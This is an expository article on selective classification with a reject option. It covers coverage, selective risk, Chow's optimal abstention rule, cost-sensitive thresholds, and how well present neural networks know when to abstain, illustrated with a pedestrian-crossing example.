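# Selective classification and the reject option as a third truth value for machine perception

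## What does it mean for a classifier to abstain?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as scanned characters into the ten digits or photographs of moles into benign and malignant. An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, however poor the input is. A selective classifier may abstain, meaning that it returns no class for an input, and its error rate covers only the inputs it classifies. The idea dates from the 1950s, and for most of its history researchers called it classification with a "reject option". Older papers use "reject" where newer ones often use "abstain", and some, such as *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), use both words for the same event.

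A program in a car might have to decide whether each image from a forward-facing camera shows a pedestrian on the crossing. The right output is yes if a woman is halfway across and no if the crossing is empty. But if a man has one foot on the kerb and the other on the first white stripe, people with a perfect view of him could disagree about whether he is on the crossing, and a sharper camera would not help them. This image is a borderline case, an input to which a concept neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for a well-informed observer.

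Most doubt in machine perception is more ordinary. Suppose rain streaks the lens and the woman in the middle of the crossing shows up as a grey smear. There is a right answer (she is on the crossing), but the image does not contain enough information to determine it. Or suppose the program was trained only on images of dry summer streets and the car meets its first snowfall. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) sorts the reasons for abstaining into ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that ambiguity rejection happens where the label itself is ambiguous given the input, and novelty rejection happens where there was little or no training data. The snow belongs under novelty. The smear and the man at the kerb both belong under ambiguity, although a clean lens would resolve the doubt about the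 woman but not the doubt about the man.

### Coverage and selective risk

The mathematics starts from a probability distribution $P$ over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ is its correct label. For the crossing, one could take $P$ to range over all the images that the car's camera will record in a year, each with the label that a careful annotator would give it. A classifier is then a function $f$ from inputs to labels. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ is the number charged when the classifier outputs $f(x)$ and the correct label is $y$. The usual choice is the 0/1 loss, which charges 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. The average loss under $P$ is the classifier's risk,

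$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

and with the 0/1 loss the risk is simply the error rate.

$P$ supplies a label for every image, including the one of the man at the kerb. If annotators disagree about him, the theory treats his label as random, much as it treats the label of the smear. This is convenient and, for many purposes, harmless, but the standard definitions therefore have no separate category for an image without a right answer.

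The probability of a label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, is the posterior. If 70 of every 100 images that look exactly like the smear carry the label yes, the posterior of yes is 0.7. The best label for such an image is yes, which will be wrong 30 times in 100 whatever the classifier. A classifier can avoid some of these errors by abstaining. The optimal rule, which goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, is to abstain whenever the highest posterior falls below a cut-off that depends on the penalty for abstaining. Real programs do not have the posterior, so they compute a confidence score as a stand-in and compare that with a threshold.

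Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a selective classifier as a pair $(f,g)$, where $f$ is a classifier and $g$ is a selection function that decides which inputs to accept. The system returns the class $f(x)$ when $g(x) = 1$ and "don't know" when $g(x) = 0$.

With a confidence score $\kappa(x)$ and a threshold $\theta$, the selection function $g$ gives 1 when $\kappa(x) \ge \theta$ and 0 otherwise. Some definitions, including the one in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), also let $g$ take values between 0 and 1, so that the system accepts an input with that probability. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) uses the symbol $\bot$ for abstention, while *Classification with Reject Option* adds a new label to the existing classes. "Abstain" is a possible output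 but never the correct label of an image in $P$, even though the second notation makes it look like another class beside yes and no. We therefore can't score an abstention as right or wrong the way we score a yes.

Two numbers describe how a selective classifier performs. Coverage is the share of inputs, under $P$, that it accepts:

$$\phi(f,g) = \mathbb{E}[g(X)].$$

Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs only:

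$$R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\, g(X)]}{\phi(f,g)}.$$

The numerator includes the loss only when $g(X) = 1$, and dividing by the coverage gives the average loss over accepted inputs. With the 0/1 loss, selective risk is the probability that an output is wrong given that the classifier produced one. On a finite set of test images, both formulas can be computed by counting.

Suppose the crossing program runs on 1,000 labelled images. The figures below are invented, and each row uses a stricter threshold than the one above it.

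| Threshold | Accepted | Abstentions | Errors on accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 60 | 100% | 6% |
| Moderate | 800 | 200 | 8 | 80% | 1% |
| Strict | 500 | 500 | 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Impossible to reach | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0/0 |

In the second row, the program accepts 800 of 1,000 images, so its coverage is 80%. It gets 8 of those 800 wrong, so its selective risk is 8/800, or 1%. Dividing the 8 errors by all 1,000 images would give 0.8%, which is a different quantity and is never higher than the selective risk.

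The second row improves on the first because the 200 images on which the program abstains contain 52 of the 60 errors it would otherwise have made. Abstaining on 200 random images would have avoided only about 12 errors and left an error rate of about 6% on the other 800. The classifier $f$ is the same in every row, so a selective classifier's improvement over $f$ depends on how well its confidence score ranks the inputs.

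A program that abstains on everything makes no errors, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) remark in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that one can trivially achieve zero risk this way. Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Selective risk alone is therefore of very little use to a buyer, and any serious statement about a selective classifier also includes the coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the relation between the two the risk-coverage trade-off. It is usually plotted as a curve, with one point for each threshold.

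In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv took an image network with 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and set a confidence threshold for a target error of 1%. Their confidence score was simply the largest of the network's ten output values. On test images not used to set the threshold, the system accepted 78.56% and got 0.92% of those wrong.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) gives a medical reason for counting only the accepted inputs. Selective risk measures the chance of a "silent" failure, a wrong output not flagged as doubtful, and a patient whose scan the system has accepted would want to know this risk. But it is an average, and the risk for a particular patient may be well above it.

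### Reading machines

The idea came out of work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked at the Burroughs Corporation, a maker of business machines, and treated the recognition of characters damaged by poor printing or by noise in the reading device as a problem in statistical decision theory. One version of the problem was to minimise the expected loss, given a number for the consequences of each decision. Another was to find the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. In present terms that is the lowest selective risk at a given coverage. (Whether one divides the errors by all characters or only by the accepted ones makes no difference here, since with the rejection rate fixed the two figures differ by a constant factor.)

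Commercial machines were already using a cruder form of rejection. *Character Sensing As An Input To Machine Translation* (Heasly, 1957) described equipment that read customers' account numbers from an oil company's invoices and punched them onto cards. The designers had drawn the ten digits so that any two differed by at least two strokes. The machine accepted a digit only if all of its strokes were present and all others were absent. One smudged or missing stroke could therefore only produce a shape that matched no digit, which the machine rejected. Two faulty strokes could still produce a wrong digit that the machine accepted.

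Each account number carried an extra check digit, computed from the others. If the machine rejected exactly one digit, its circuits used the check digit to calculate the missing one, and the card came out correct. Heasly points out that a rejected digit is more useful than a wrong one. A rejection shows which position to repair, while a wrong digit would have upset the check sum without showing where the error was. In other reading systems, a document with an unreadable character dropped into a separate stacker, and an operator later read the character and typed it in.

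The rejection caused little trouble because the rest of the system could draw on redundant information or a person with a keyboard, and a gasoline invoice could wait.

### Why a specification writer might want a third output

A formal specification states mathematically what a system must do, precisely enough that a proof or a test can settle whether the system does it. A natural first specification for the crossing program is to output yes for every image in which a pedestrian is on the crossing, and no for every other image. This two-valued requirement needs a right answer for every image. The man with one foot on the kerb is therefore a problem even before training, because it is unclear whether he is on the crossing.

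A sharp definition of "on the crossing" would leave the doubtful images doubtful for the program, and probably for the annotators as well. If the phrase meant that any part of either shoe is past the edge of the kerb, the man would be on the crossing. But so would someone waiting with a toe over the edge, and at forty metres the camera may not resolve a toe.

A third output seems to offer a way out. The specification writer can ask for

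$$\Pr(f(X) \neq Y \mid g(X) = 1) \le 0.01 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(f,g) \ge 0.8,$$

that is, at most 1% error on accepted images and at least 80% coverage. This looks like it needs right answers only for the images that the program accepts. The man at the kerb can go into the other 20%, and nobody has to rule on him. It is then a short step to treat the abstention as a third truth value, "undecided" (U for short), beside true and false, as some systems of logic do.

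But the condition $g(X) = 1$ selects images by their confidence score, and a high score does not indicate that the concept clearly applies or clearly fails to apply. If the program outputs no for the man at the kerb with a score above the threshold, his image is accepted, and somebody has to decide whether that output was an error. The third output spares the specification writer this decision only if the program abstains on unclear cases like this one, and the two inequalities do not require it to.

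Even if the program abstains in roughly the right places, we still need to check that its error on accepted inputs is low. Engineers are familiar with requirements of this general form. *Performance evaluation of document image algorithms* states the requirement for a recognition task in terms of the probability that the algorithm fails, and asks for test data complete enough to test that requirement statistically. But El-Yaniv and Wiener note that coverage and risk are both unknown at the outset, because both depend on an unknown distribution. The count of eight errors in 800 applies only to those images. The next 800 might contain fifteen errors, and images from another city, or from winter, might contain many more.

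The other question is what the rest of the system must do when the classifier abstains. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a driving network that disengages and alerts the human driver. The oil company's machine could leave a column empty until the check digit filled it. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second, and its planner, which chooses actions based on perception's output, must control speed and steering during that second whether or not an output arrives. It needs a fallback for when perception does not give the answer the normal plan requires. Keeping the same speed is one possible fallback, and for the man at the kerb it has the same effect as an output of "no".

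## When should a classifier abstain?

A classifier that abstains too rarely makes avoidable errors, while one that abstains too often leaves too much to a later stage, such as a planner or a person. Balancing the two requires assigning a loss to each. Suppose a correct output has a loss of 0, a wrong output has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of $c$, between 0 and 1. Chow found the best policy for these losses and published his full analysis of it in 1970.

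### Chow's rule

Take a single image $x$. If the program outputs the label $k$, it is right with probability $p(k \mid x)$, so its expected loss is $1 - p(k \mid x)$. The label with the largest posterior therefore has the smallest expected loss. Write $m(x)$ for that largest posterior. The program faces an expected loss of $1 - m(x)$ if it answers and a certain loss of $c$ if it abstains. Answering is at least as cheap when

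$$1 - m(x) \le c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad m(x) \ge 1 - c.$$

Chow's rule is to output the most probable label in that case and to abstain otherwise. The average loss over all images is just the average of these single-image losses, so a program that takes the cheaper option every time has the lowest average loss possible under $P$. (When $m(x)$ equals $1 - c$ exactly, both options cost the same.)

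For the rain-smeared image with a posterior of 0.7 for yes, answering yes has an expected loss of 0.3. The program should therefore abstain if the abstention loss $c$ is 0.1 and output yes if it is 0.35. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the error loss to the abstention loss, so losses of 10 and 1 give the same cut-off as 1 and 0.1. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (Combes and Ferrie, 2015) works out the version with arbitrary losses.

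With two classes, the larger posterior is at least 1/2, so the expected loss from choosing that class is at most 1/2. Abstaining is therefore pointless if its loss is 1/2 or more. With $K$ classes, the largest posterior can be as low as $1/K$, so the limit rises to $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.9 for a classifier that reads the ten digits.

At the other extreme, $c = 0$, the program should answer only when its answer is certain to be correct, and a program that abstains on everything does equally well. Combes and Ferrie, physicists writing about experiments that discard some of their data, ask why anyone would run the experiment if discarding were free.

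Chow's rule uses very little of the information in the posterior. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that with $c = 0.2$ the output depends only on whether the posterior of yes is above 0.8, below 0.2 or in between. Posteriors of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore give the same output.

### Trading errors for abstentions

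Let $q$ be the posterior probability that a pedestrian is on the crossing, and suppose that $q$ is uniform on $[0,1]$. A real camera would produce far more easy images, with $q$ near 0 or 1, than this assumes. Under Chow's rule the program outputs "clear" when $q \le c$, "pedestrian" when $q \ge 1 - c$, and abstains in between. The two accepted strips each have width $c$, so coverage is $2c$. Within each strip the probability of an error is uniform between 0 and $c$, so the selective risk is $c/2$. With $c = 0.1$, the program accepts 20% of images and gets 5% of those wrong.

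The table gives the expected counts for 1,000 such images.

| Abstention cost $c$ | Abstentions | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 250 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 160 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 400 | 90 | 60% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 600 | 40 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 800 | 10 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 980 | 0.1 | 2% | 0.5% |

At $c = 0.1$ the total loss is 90, with 10 from errors and 80 from abstentions. Answering every image would give a loss of 250, and abstaining on every image would give 100. So in this example, using the program reduces the loss by only 10% compared with switching it off.

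The first 200 abstentions remove 90 errors. The next 200 remove 70, then 50, then 30. To see why the returns diminish, let $E$ be the share of all images that the program gets wrong and $R$ the share on which it abstains. (This $R$ is a rate, unrelated to the risk $R(f)$.) Here $E = 2c \times c/2 = c^2$ and $R = 1 - 2c$. Differentiating both with respect to $c$ gives $2c$ and $-2$, and so

$$\frac{dE}{dR} = \frac{2c}{-2} = -c.$$

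Chow showed that this relation holds generally. If we lower $c$ slightly, the program abstains on a few more images, each with an error probability of almost exactly $c$. Abstaining on a further share $\delta$ of all images therefore removes errors amounting to about $c\delta$ of all images. The program abstains first on the images it is most likely to misclassify, so each further abstention removes fewer errors.

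Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, write the two rates in a form that makes the proof short. Let $f(w)$ be the density of the larger posterior $w$ in a two-class problem, and let $t = 1 - c$ be the cut-off. Then

$$R = \int_{1/2}^{t} f(w)\,dw, \qquad E = \int_{t}^{1} (1-w)\,f(w)\,dw.$$

The derivatives with respect to $t$ are $f(t)$ and $-(1-t)f(t)$, and their ratio is $-(1-t) = -c$.

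Hellman and Raviv also derive a limit on how often the rule can abstain. Each image on which the program abstains had an error probability of at least $c$, so $cR$ cannot exceed the error rate without abstention. If the best possible classifier for the crossing gets 6% of images wrong and $c = 0.1$, Chow's rule abstains on at most 60% of all images. With $c = 0.3$, the limit is 20%.

A less obvious consequence is that the abstention rate determines the error rate. Adding up the small steps $dE = -c\,dR$ gives

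$$E(c) = -\int_0^c c'\,dR(c').$$

Counting abstentions requires no labels, so an engineer with exact posteriors could run the classifier on unlabelled images, record how often it abstains at each value of $c$, and calculate its error rate from those frequencies.

Combes and Ferrie apply the theory to telling apart two quantum states that no measurement can separate perfectly. For states 22.5 degrees apart, a forced answer is wrong about 31% of the time. If abstaining carries a loss of 0.3, the best strategy abstains in about 72% of cases and errs in about 4%. Its expected loss is roughly 0.26, a modest improvement on the 0.31 from always answering, given how often it abstains. A better detector would not reduce this loss, because the limit comes from physics.

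### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The single price for errors does not suit a pedestrian crossing, where a miss can kill someone and a false alarm means braking for nothing. Suppose a miss costs 100, a false alarm 5 and an abstention 1. For an image with pedestrian probability $q$, the expected losses are

$$\text{clear: } 100q, \qquad \text{pedestrian: } 5(1-q), \qquad \text{abstain: } 1.$$

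"Clear" has the lowest expected loss when $100q \le 1$, or $q \le 0.01$. "Pedestrian" has the lowest expected loss when $5(1-q) \le 1$, or $q \ge 0.8$. The program abstains when $q$ is between 0.01 and 0.8.

The program abstains on an image with $q = 0.03$, which is 97% likely to show an empty crossing, but outputs "pedestrian" for an image with $q = 0.85$, although that label is less certain. If the abstention cost rises to 4, perhaps because other drivers rear-end a car that keeps hesitating, the thresholds move to 0.04 and 0.2. The program then outputs "pedestrian" even at $q = 0.5$, where uncertainty is greatest.

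| Pedestrian probability $q$ | Error 1, abstention 0.1 | Miss 100, false alarm 5, abstention 1 | Miss 100, false alarm 5, abstention 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | clear | abstain | clear |
| 0.15 | abstain | abstain | abstain |
| 0.50 | abstain | abstain | pedestrian |
| 0.85 | abstain | pedestrian | pedestrian |

Whether the program abstains therefore depends on the penalties for errors and abstentions as well as on how doubtful the image is. Anyone who sees only that it abstained cannot tell how doubtful the image was without knowing those penalties.

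Abstaining is worthwhile only if its loss is low enough. Without the option to abstain, the program would switch from "clear" to "pedestrian" at $q = 5/105$, about 0.048, where both outputs have an expected loss of about 4.76. The expected loss of the better output is highest at that point, so if the loss for abstaining is above 4.76, the program should never abstain. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the general condition: the loss for abstaining must be below the product of the two error losses divided by their sum.

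With $q$ uniform again, the program with thresholds 0.01 and 0.8 has a coverage of 21% and an error rate of about 9.5% on accepted images, compared with 5% for the equal-cost program with $c = 0.1$. In 1,000 images, it makes 20 false alarms and 0.05 misses, while the equal-cost program makes 5 of each. With losses of 100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for an abstention, the total losses are 895 and 1,325 respectively. Selective risk measured as an error rate would therefore rank the two programs in the wrong order, so a buyer who cares about misses needs either separate figures for the two kinds of error or a selective risk that includes the unequal losses.

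An abstention might also cost more when there is a pedestrian than when there is none. Hu's formulas allow for this with six costs, one for each pairing of a true class with an output. But these costs affect the program's behaviour only through the two thresholds. If a miss costs 101, a false alarm 9, and an abstention 2 when there is a pedestrian and 1 when there is none, the thresholds are again 0.01 and 0.8. Hu calls this redundancy an intrinsic problem for interpreting the costs, because nobody can work out from a program's behaviour what cost its designers assigned to a miss.

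Yiyu Yao, a computer scientist, reached the same two thresholds from rough-set theory, which describes a set by sorting objects into those that the available information places inside it, those that it places outside, and a boundary region that it leaves open. Yao, in *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, attaches an action to each region: accept, reject, and abstain or defer. The costs of these actions fix the thresholds, and the prices 100, 5 and 1 give 0.8 for accepting and 0.01 for rejecting. ("Reject" here means deciding that the object is outside the set, so it corresponds to the output "clear" and not to an abstention.)

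*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies Yao's scheme to a robot that can execute a person's instruction, ask a question or refuse. The loss is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking has a loss of 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability of "clear" is above 18/19, about 0.95, refuses it below 0.4, and asks in between. With losses for ambiguous and infeasible instructions added, the robot's decision program executed none of 142 unsafe test instructions. On household instructions its average loss was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, one of which was to describe the losses to the language model in its prompt.

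### Three problems with one form of solution

Engineers often cannot name an abstention cost. It depends on what the planner does next, and it may come in different units from the cost of an error, such as seconds of delay against injuries. They might prefer to fix a limit on errors or a minimum share of answers. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek compare three versions of the problem:

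- fix the abstention cost and minimise the average loss;
- cap the selective risk and maximise coverage;
- set a floor on coverage and minimise the selective risk.

They prove that all three have a solution of the same form. Let $r(x)$ be the expected loss of the best label for $x$, which is $1 - m(x)$ under the 0/1 loss. The selective classifier predicts the best label when $r(x)$ is below some threshold $\alpha$ and abstains when it is above. Inputs exactly at the threshold may need special treatment. Unequal losses for different errors fit the same form, because a single threshold on the expected loss becomes the two thresholds 0.01 and 0.8 on the probability $q$.

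With a floor on coverage, the best program accepts images in order of expected loss, starting from the lowest. If it accepted an image with an expected loss of 0.3 and abstained on an equally common one with 0.1, swapping them would lower the selective risk without changing coverage. With a cap on selective risk, each accepted image with an expected loss below the cap adds slack, and each one above it uses some up. The program gets the most coverage by accepting images in the same order until the slack runs out.

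In the uniform example, an abstention cost of 0.1, a 5% cap on the error rate among accepted images and a 20% floor on coverage all produce the same program. Its threshold on expected loss is 0.1, twice the cap, so it accepts some images with an error probability of almost 10%.

How far the threshold lies above the cap depends on the mix of images. Suppose half of the images are perfectly clear, with no chance of error, and $q$ is uniform for the rest. The best program under a 5% cap then accepts images with an error probability of up to about 28%, because the clear images bring down the average error. Fixing a cap therefore in effect sets an abstention cost, which changes with the mix of images. It was 0.1 in the uniform case and is about 0.28 here. If the abstention cost is fixed instead, the threshold stays the same while the selective risk and the coverage change.

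### Tossing a coin at the threshold

A hard threshold is not always enough for the cap and the floor. Suppose the cap on selective risk is 2%, and 60% of the images are taken in daylight, each with an error probability of 1%, while 40% are taken at dusk, each with 6%. If the program accepts only the daylight images, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 1%. If it accepts everything, its selective risk is 3%, which breaks the cap. A threshold can't accept only some of the dusk images, because they all have the same expected loss.

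The program can increase coverage by accepting some dusk images at random. The daylight images leave slack of $0.6 \times (0.02 - 0.01) = 0.006$ under the 2% risk limit, and accepting all dusk images would use $0.4 \times (0.06 - 0.02) = 0.016$. The program can therefore accept each dusk image with probability $0.006/0.016 = 0.375$, which brings coverage to 75% at a selective risk of exactly 2%. If coverage had to be at least 80%, the program would accept half of the dusk images, with a selective risk of 2.25%.

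The coin is unnecessary when the abstention cost is fixed, because answering and abstaining then have the same expected loss at the threshold. It is also unnecessary when expected losses vary smoothly, because almost no image then falls exactly at the threshold. In other cases, the program can replace the coin with any arbitrary feature that splits the dusk images in the right proportion and has nothing to do with their difficulty, because the theorem restricts only the total share of threshold images that the program accepts.

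### When the probabilities are only estimates

Everything so far assumes exact posteriors, but real programs only estimate them. If a program estimates 0.95 for "pedestrian" on images where the true probability is 0.8, then at $c = 0.1$ it answers, with an average loss of 0.2, when abstaining would have given a loss of 0.1. Calculating errors from abstentions also fails when the estimates are wrong. A program that outputs 0.99 for every image never abstains at $c = 0.1$, and the formula gives an error rate of 1% however many mistakes it makes.

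*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) separates the two sources of loss using cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability a program gave to the correct label. The expected loss on an input is the entropy of the true posterior, which measures how random the label is, plus the KL divergence between the true posterior and the program's estimate, which measures how far off the estimate is. The program should abstain when this sum exceeds the abstention cost, so the more random the label, the less estimation error it takes to justify abstaining. Calculating either term requires the true posterior, so the formula shows what a good abstention rule must account for but doesn't provide a usable rule.

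Coarse probability estimates also cause problems. Derner estimated probabilities partly by asking a language model the same question ten times and counting votes, and the vote was often unanimous. All unanimous cases then share one probability, so the rule treats them alike. If a unanimous "clear" was right less often in past data than the threshold requires, the robot never executes anything. This happened with two of Derner's six model configurations when the votes were the only evidence. On one benchmark, these two had an average loss of 0.49 per instruction. Combining the votes with graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk reduced their losses to 0.13 and 0.09.

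Since Chow's rule depends only on which side of the thresholds the posterior falls, a program can also try to learn that directly. Charoenphakdee and colleagues do this with cost-sensitive classifiers, which penalize the two kinds of error differently. For $c = 0.2$, they would train one classifier with false alarms penalized four times as heavily as misses, so that ideally it outputs "pedestrian" only when $q > 0.8$, and another with the penalties swapped, so that the threshold is $q > 0.2$. The program gives the classifiers' output if they agree and abstains if they disagree. For $K$ classes, the method uses $K$ such classifiers, one for each class against the rest.

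Training a strict and a lenient classifier avoids estimating probabilities, which Charoenphakdee and colleagues consider unreliable when the model is very flexible, as deep neural networks are. But two separately trained classifiers still learn from limited data, so for some image the strict one might output "pedestrian" where the lenient one outputs "clear", which could never happen if both were exact. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes a way to train standard binary classifiers so that their boundaries cannot cross.

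Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are wrong. They leave the estimates unchanged and propose a separate threshold for each class. Suppose $c = 0.1$, and the crossing program's estimates run high for "pedestrian" and low for "clear", so that an estimate of 0.96 for "pedestrian" or 0.84 for "clear" corresponds to a true probability of 0.9. A single threshold of 0.9 accepts some "pedestrian" outputs that are too risky and abstains on some "clear" outputs that are safe enough. Raising or lowering it makes one of these faults worse. Thresholds of 0.96 for "pedestrian" and 0.84 for "clear" correct both.

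Fumera and colleagues report that their class-specific thresholds did better than a single threshold in tests on multisensor remote-sensing images of land. The best set of class thresholds can't be worse than the best single threshold, because every class can be given the same value. But the thresholds must be estimated from labelled data, and with many classes there may be few examples of each.

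Class thresholds help when the estimates for a class are all off in the same direction, but not when the errors differ from image to image within the class. Suppose the program estimates 0.96 for "clear" on both an ordinary summer street, where the true probability is 0.99, and the first snowy street it has seen, where the true probability is 0.6. The snowy street calls for novelty rejection, which Hu calls "distance reject", but that test has to use something other than the estimate, which is the same for both streets.

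## How well do present systems know when to abstain?

Chow's rule requires the posterior, but a trained network has only a confidence score in its place, so how well it abstains depends on how well that score separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Where the score comes from

A neural network classifier ends with one raw number $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1:

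$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the crossing program computes 2.0 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "clear", its softmax outputs are about 0.82 and 0.18. The simplest confidence score is the larger of the two, 0.82. Geifman and El-Yaniv used this score in 2017 for CIFAR-10 and for a certified error rate on the much larger ImageNet collection. It requires no extra computation, and more elaborate scores often perform no better. But the outputs add up to 1 even for the first snowy street the program sees, and the formula does not measure how unusual the image is.

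A second kind of score comes from an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Suppose one network gives 0.97 for "clear" on the snowy street, while four others give 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.4. Their average is 0.64, so a program with a threshold of 0.9 would abstain on an image that the first network alone would have accepted. The drawback is that the program must run all five networks on every image.

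The third approach trains the selection function along with the classifier, so that training can concentrate on the inputs the network will accept. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this in *SelectiveNet* and reported a better trade-off between risk and coverage than they got by thresholding an ordinary network's confidence. But later experiments in *Towards Better Selective Classification* suggest that such methods do well because the training produces a better classifier, and that the separate selection mechanism adds little. Selecting inputs by the classifier's own scores instead gave better results.

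### Drawing the curve and measuring the area under it

A risk-coverage curve shows how a classifier's error rate changes as it accepts more test images, in order from the highest confidence score to the lowest. The horizontal axis is the share of images accepted, and the vertical axis is the error rate among them. With a good score, the error rate stays near zero until a large share of the images has been accepted, then rises to the classifier's ordinary error rate when all of them are.

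Two invented programs are each tested on ten images. Program A makes two errors, on its most confident image and on its least confident one. Program B makes three errors, on the images it ranks fourth, fifth and sixth in confidence.

| Coverage | Selective risk, program A | Selective risk, program B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 17% | 50% |
| 90% | 11% | 33% |
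| 100% | 20% | 30% |

Researchers usually summarise a curve by the area under it, which here is the average selective risk over the ten steps. A lower area is better, and B's is lower (0.259 against 0.303 for A), even though A is right more often (80% against 70%). A also ranks its answers better, since a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 50% of the time for A and 43% for B.

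In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub and colleagues trace this kind of reversal to the denominator of selective risk, which is the number of accepted images. At low coverage that number is small, so one confident error produces a large spike. In the example, an error on the most confident image adds 29 times as much to the area as an error on the least confident one. The paper proposes dividing the errors on accepted images by the number of all images instead. The area under the new curve is 0.11 for A and 0.18 for B, which puts A ahead. An error on the most confident image then adds only ten times as much as one on the least confident.

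Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image collections, and the new measure changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, the old measure gave a better score to the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking. The better method made 446 errors on the test images, and its four most confident errors caused the first four spikes in its curve.

This argument is about comparing methods in general, before anyone has chosen a threshold. A designer who knows that a program will accept only 30% of images should still choose B, which makes no errors at that coverage. Both areas average over coverages the designer will never use, so the curve is the better guide once the coverage is known.

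### The gap to an ideal classifier

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 already trained ImageNet classifiers on several measures, including coverage, the share of inputs each could answer while meeting a required accuracy. They found that pretraining sometimes makes a classifier worse at selecting what to answer, so someone choosing a classifier can't assume that a strong training recipe produces good abstention.

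Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, asked what causes the shortfall. Their yardstick is an imaginary classifier with the same answers as the real one but a perfect ranking, so that it accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If its accuracy on all inputs is $a$, its accuracy at coverage $c$ is

$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a, \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

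The gap at coverage $c$ is this figure minus the real classifier's accuracy on the inputs it accepts. The crossing program from the first example is right on 94% of all images, so the ideal version would make no errors at 80% coverage. The real one has a selective risk of 1% at that coverage, so the gap is one percentage point. At 97% coverage, even the ideal version would be right on only 94/97, or 96.9%, of accepted images.

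Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by the sum of five parts.

| Part | What it might look like at the crossing | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Identical grey smears, some with a pedestrian and some without | Better labels, if the noise comes from annotators' mistakes |
| Approximation error | The network is too simple to recognise a half-hidden pedestrian | A larger network, or one that learns from a stronger network |
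| Ranking error | A misread shadow gets a higher score than a plain view of a woman crossing | Ensembles, or a score that uses more of the network's internal features |
| Statistical noise | Only 200 labelled images for setting the threshold | More labelled images |
| Deployment slack | The first snowfall, or training that stopped too early | Adapting to new data, or better training |

Statistical noise shrinks with the square root of the number of test images, so halving it takes four times as many. No network can remove Bayes noise, such as the unavoidable errors on the rain-smeared images.

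The five parts do not measure how much of the gap each cause accounts for. Below 94% coverage, the ideal crossing program makes no errors, so the gap equals the selective risk. The chance of error on each accepted image is the chance that the best possible classifier would err plus whatever the actual network adds. On a natural reading of the definitions, these are Bayes noise and approximation error, so together they already make up the whole gap. Ranking error is then added on top, which makes the sum a valid upper bound on the gap but not a breakdown of it. Rabanser and Papernot caution that the parts interact and that a larger network often improves both its answers and its ranking. Their measure also counts every error equally, whether a miss or a false alarm.

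### Which remedies helped

Rabanser and Papernot trained three networks of increasing size on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on a collection of car photographs. The larger networks came closer to their ideal curves.

They also tested whether calibration helps. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides each raw number $z_k$ by the same constant before applying softmax. On CIFAR-100, it made the scores much better calibrated but left the gap almost unchanged.

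In the crossing program, which has two classes, temperature scaling cannot change coverage or selective risk at the best threshold. The larger output depends only on the difference between the two raw numbers, and dividing every difference by the same constant leaves the images in the same order. With three or more classes, the order can change, but usually only slightly. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one image has outputs of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and another has 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03. Dividing the raw numbers by three changes the largest outputs to 0.41 and 0.43, so the second image moves ahead of the first. Galil and colleagues found some improvement from temperature scaling on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

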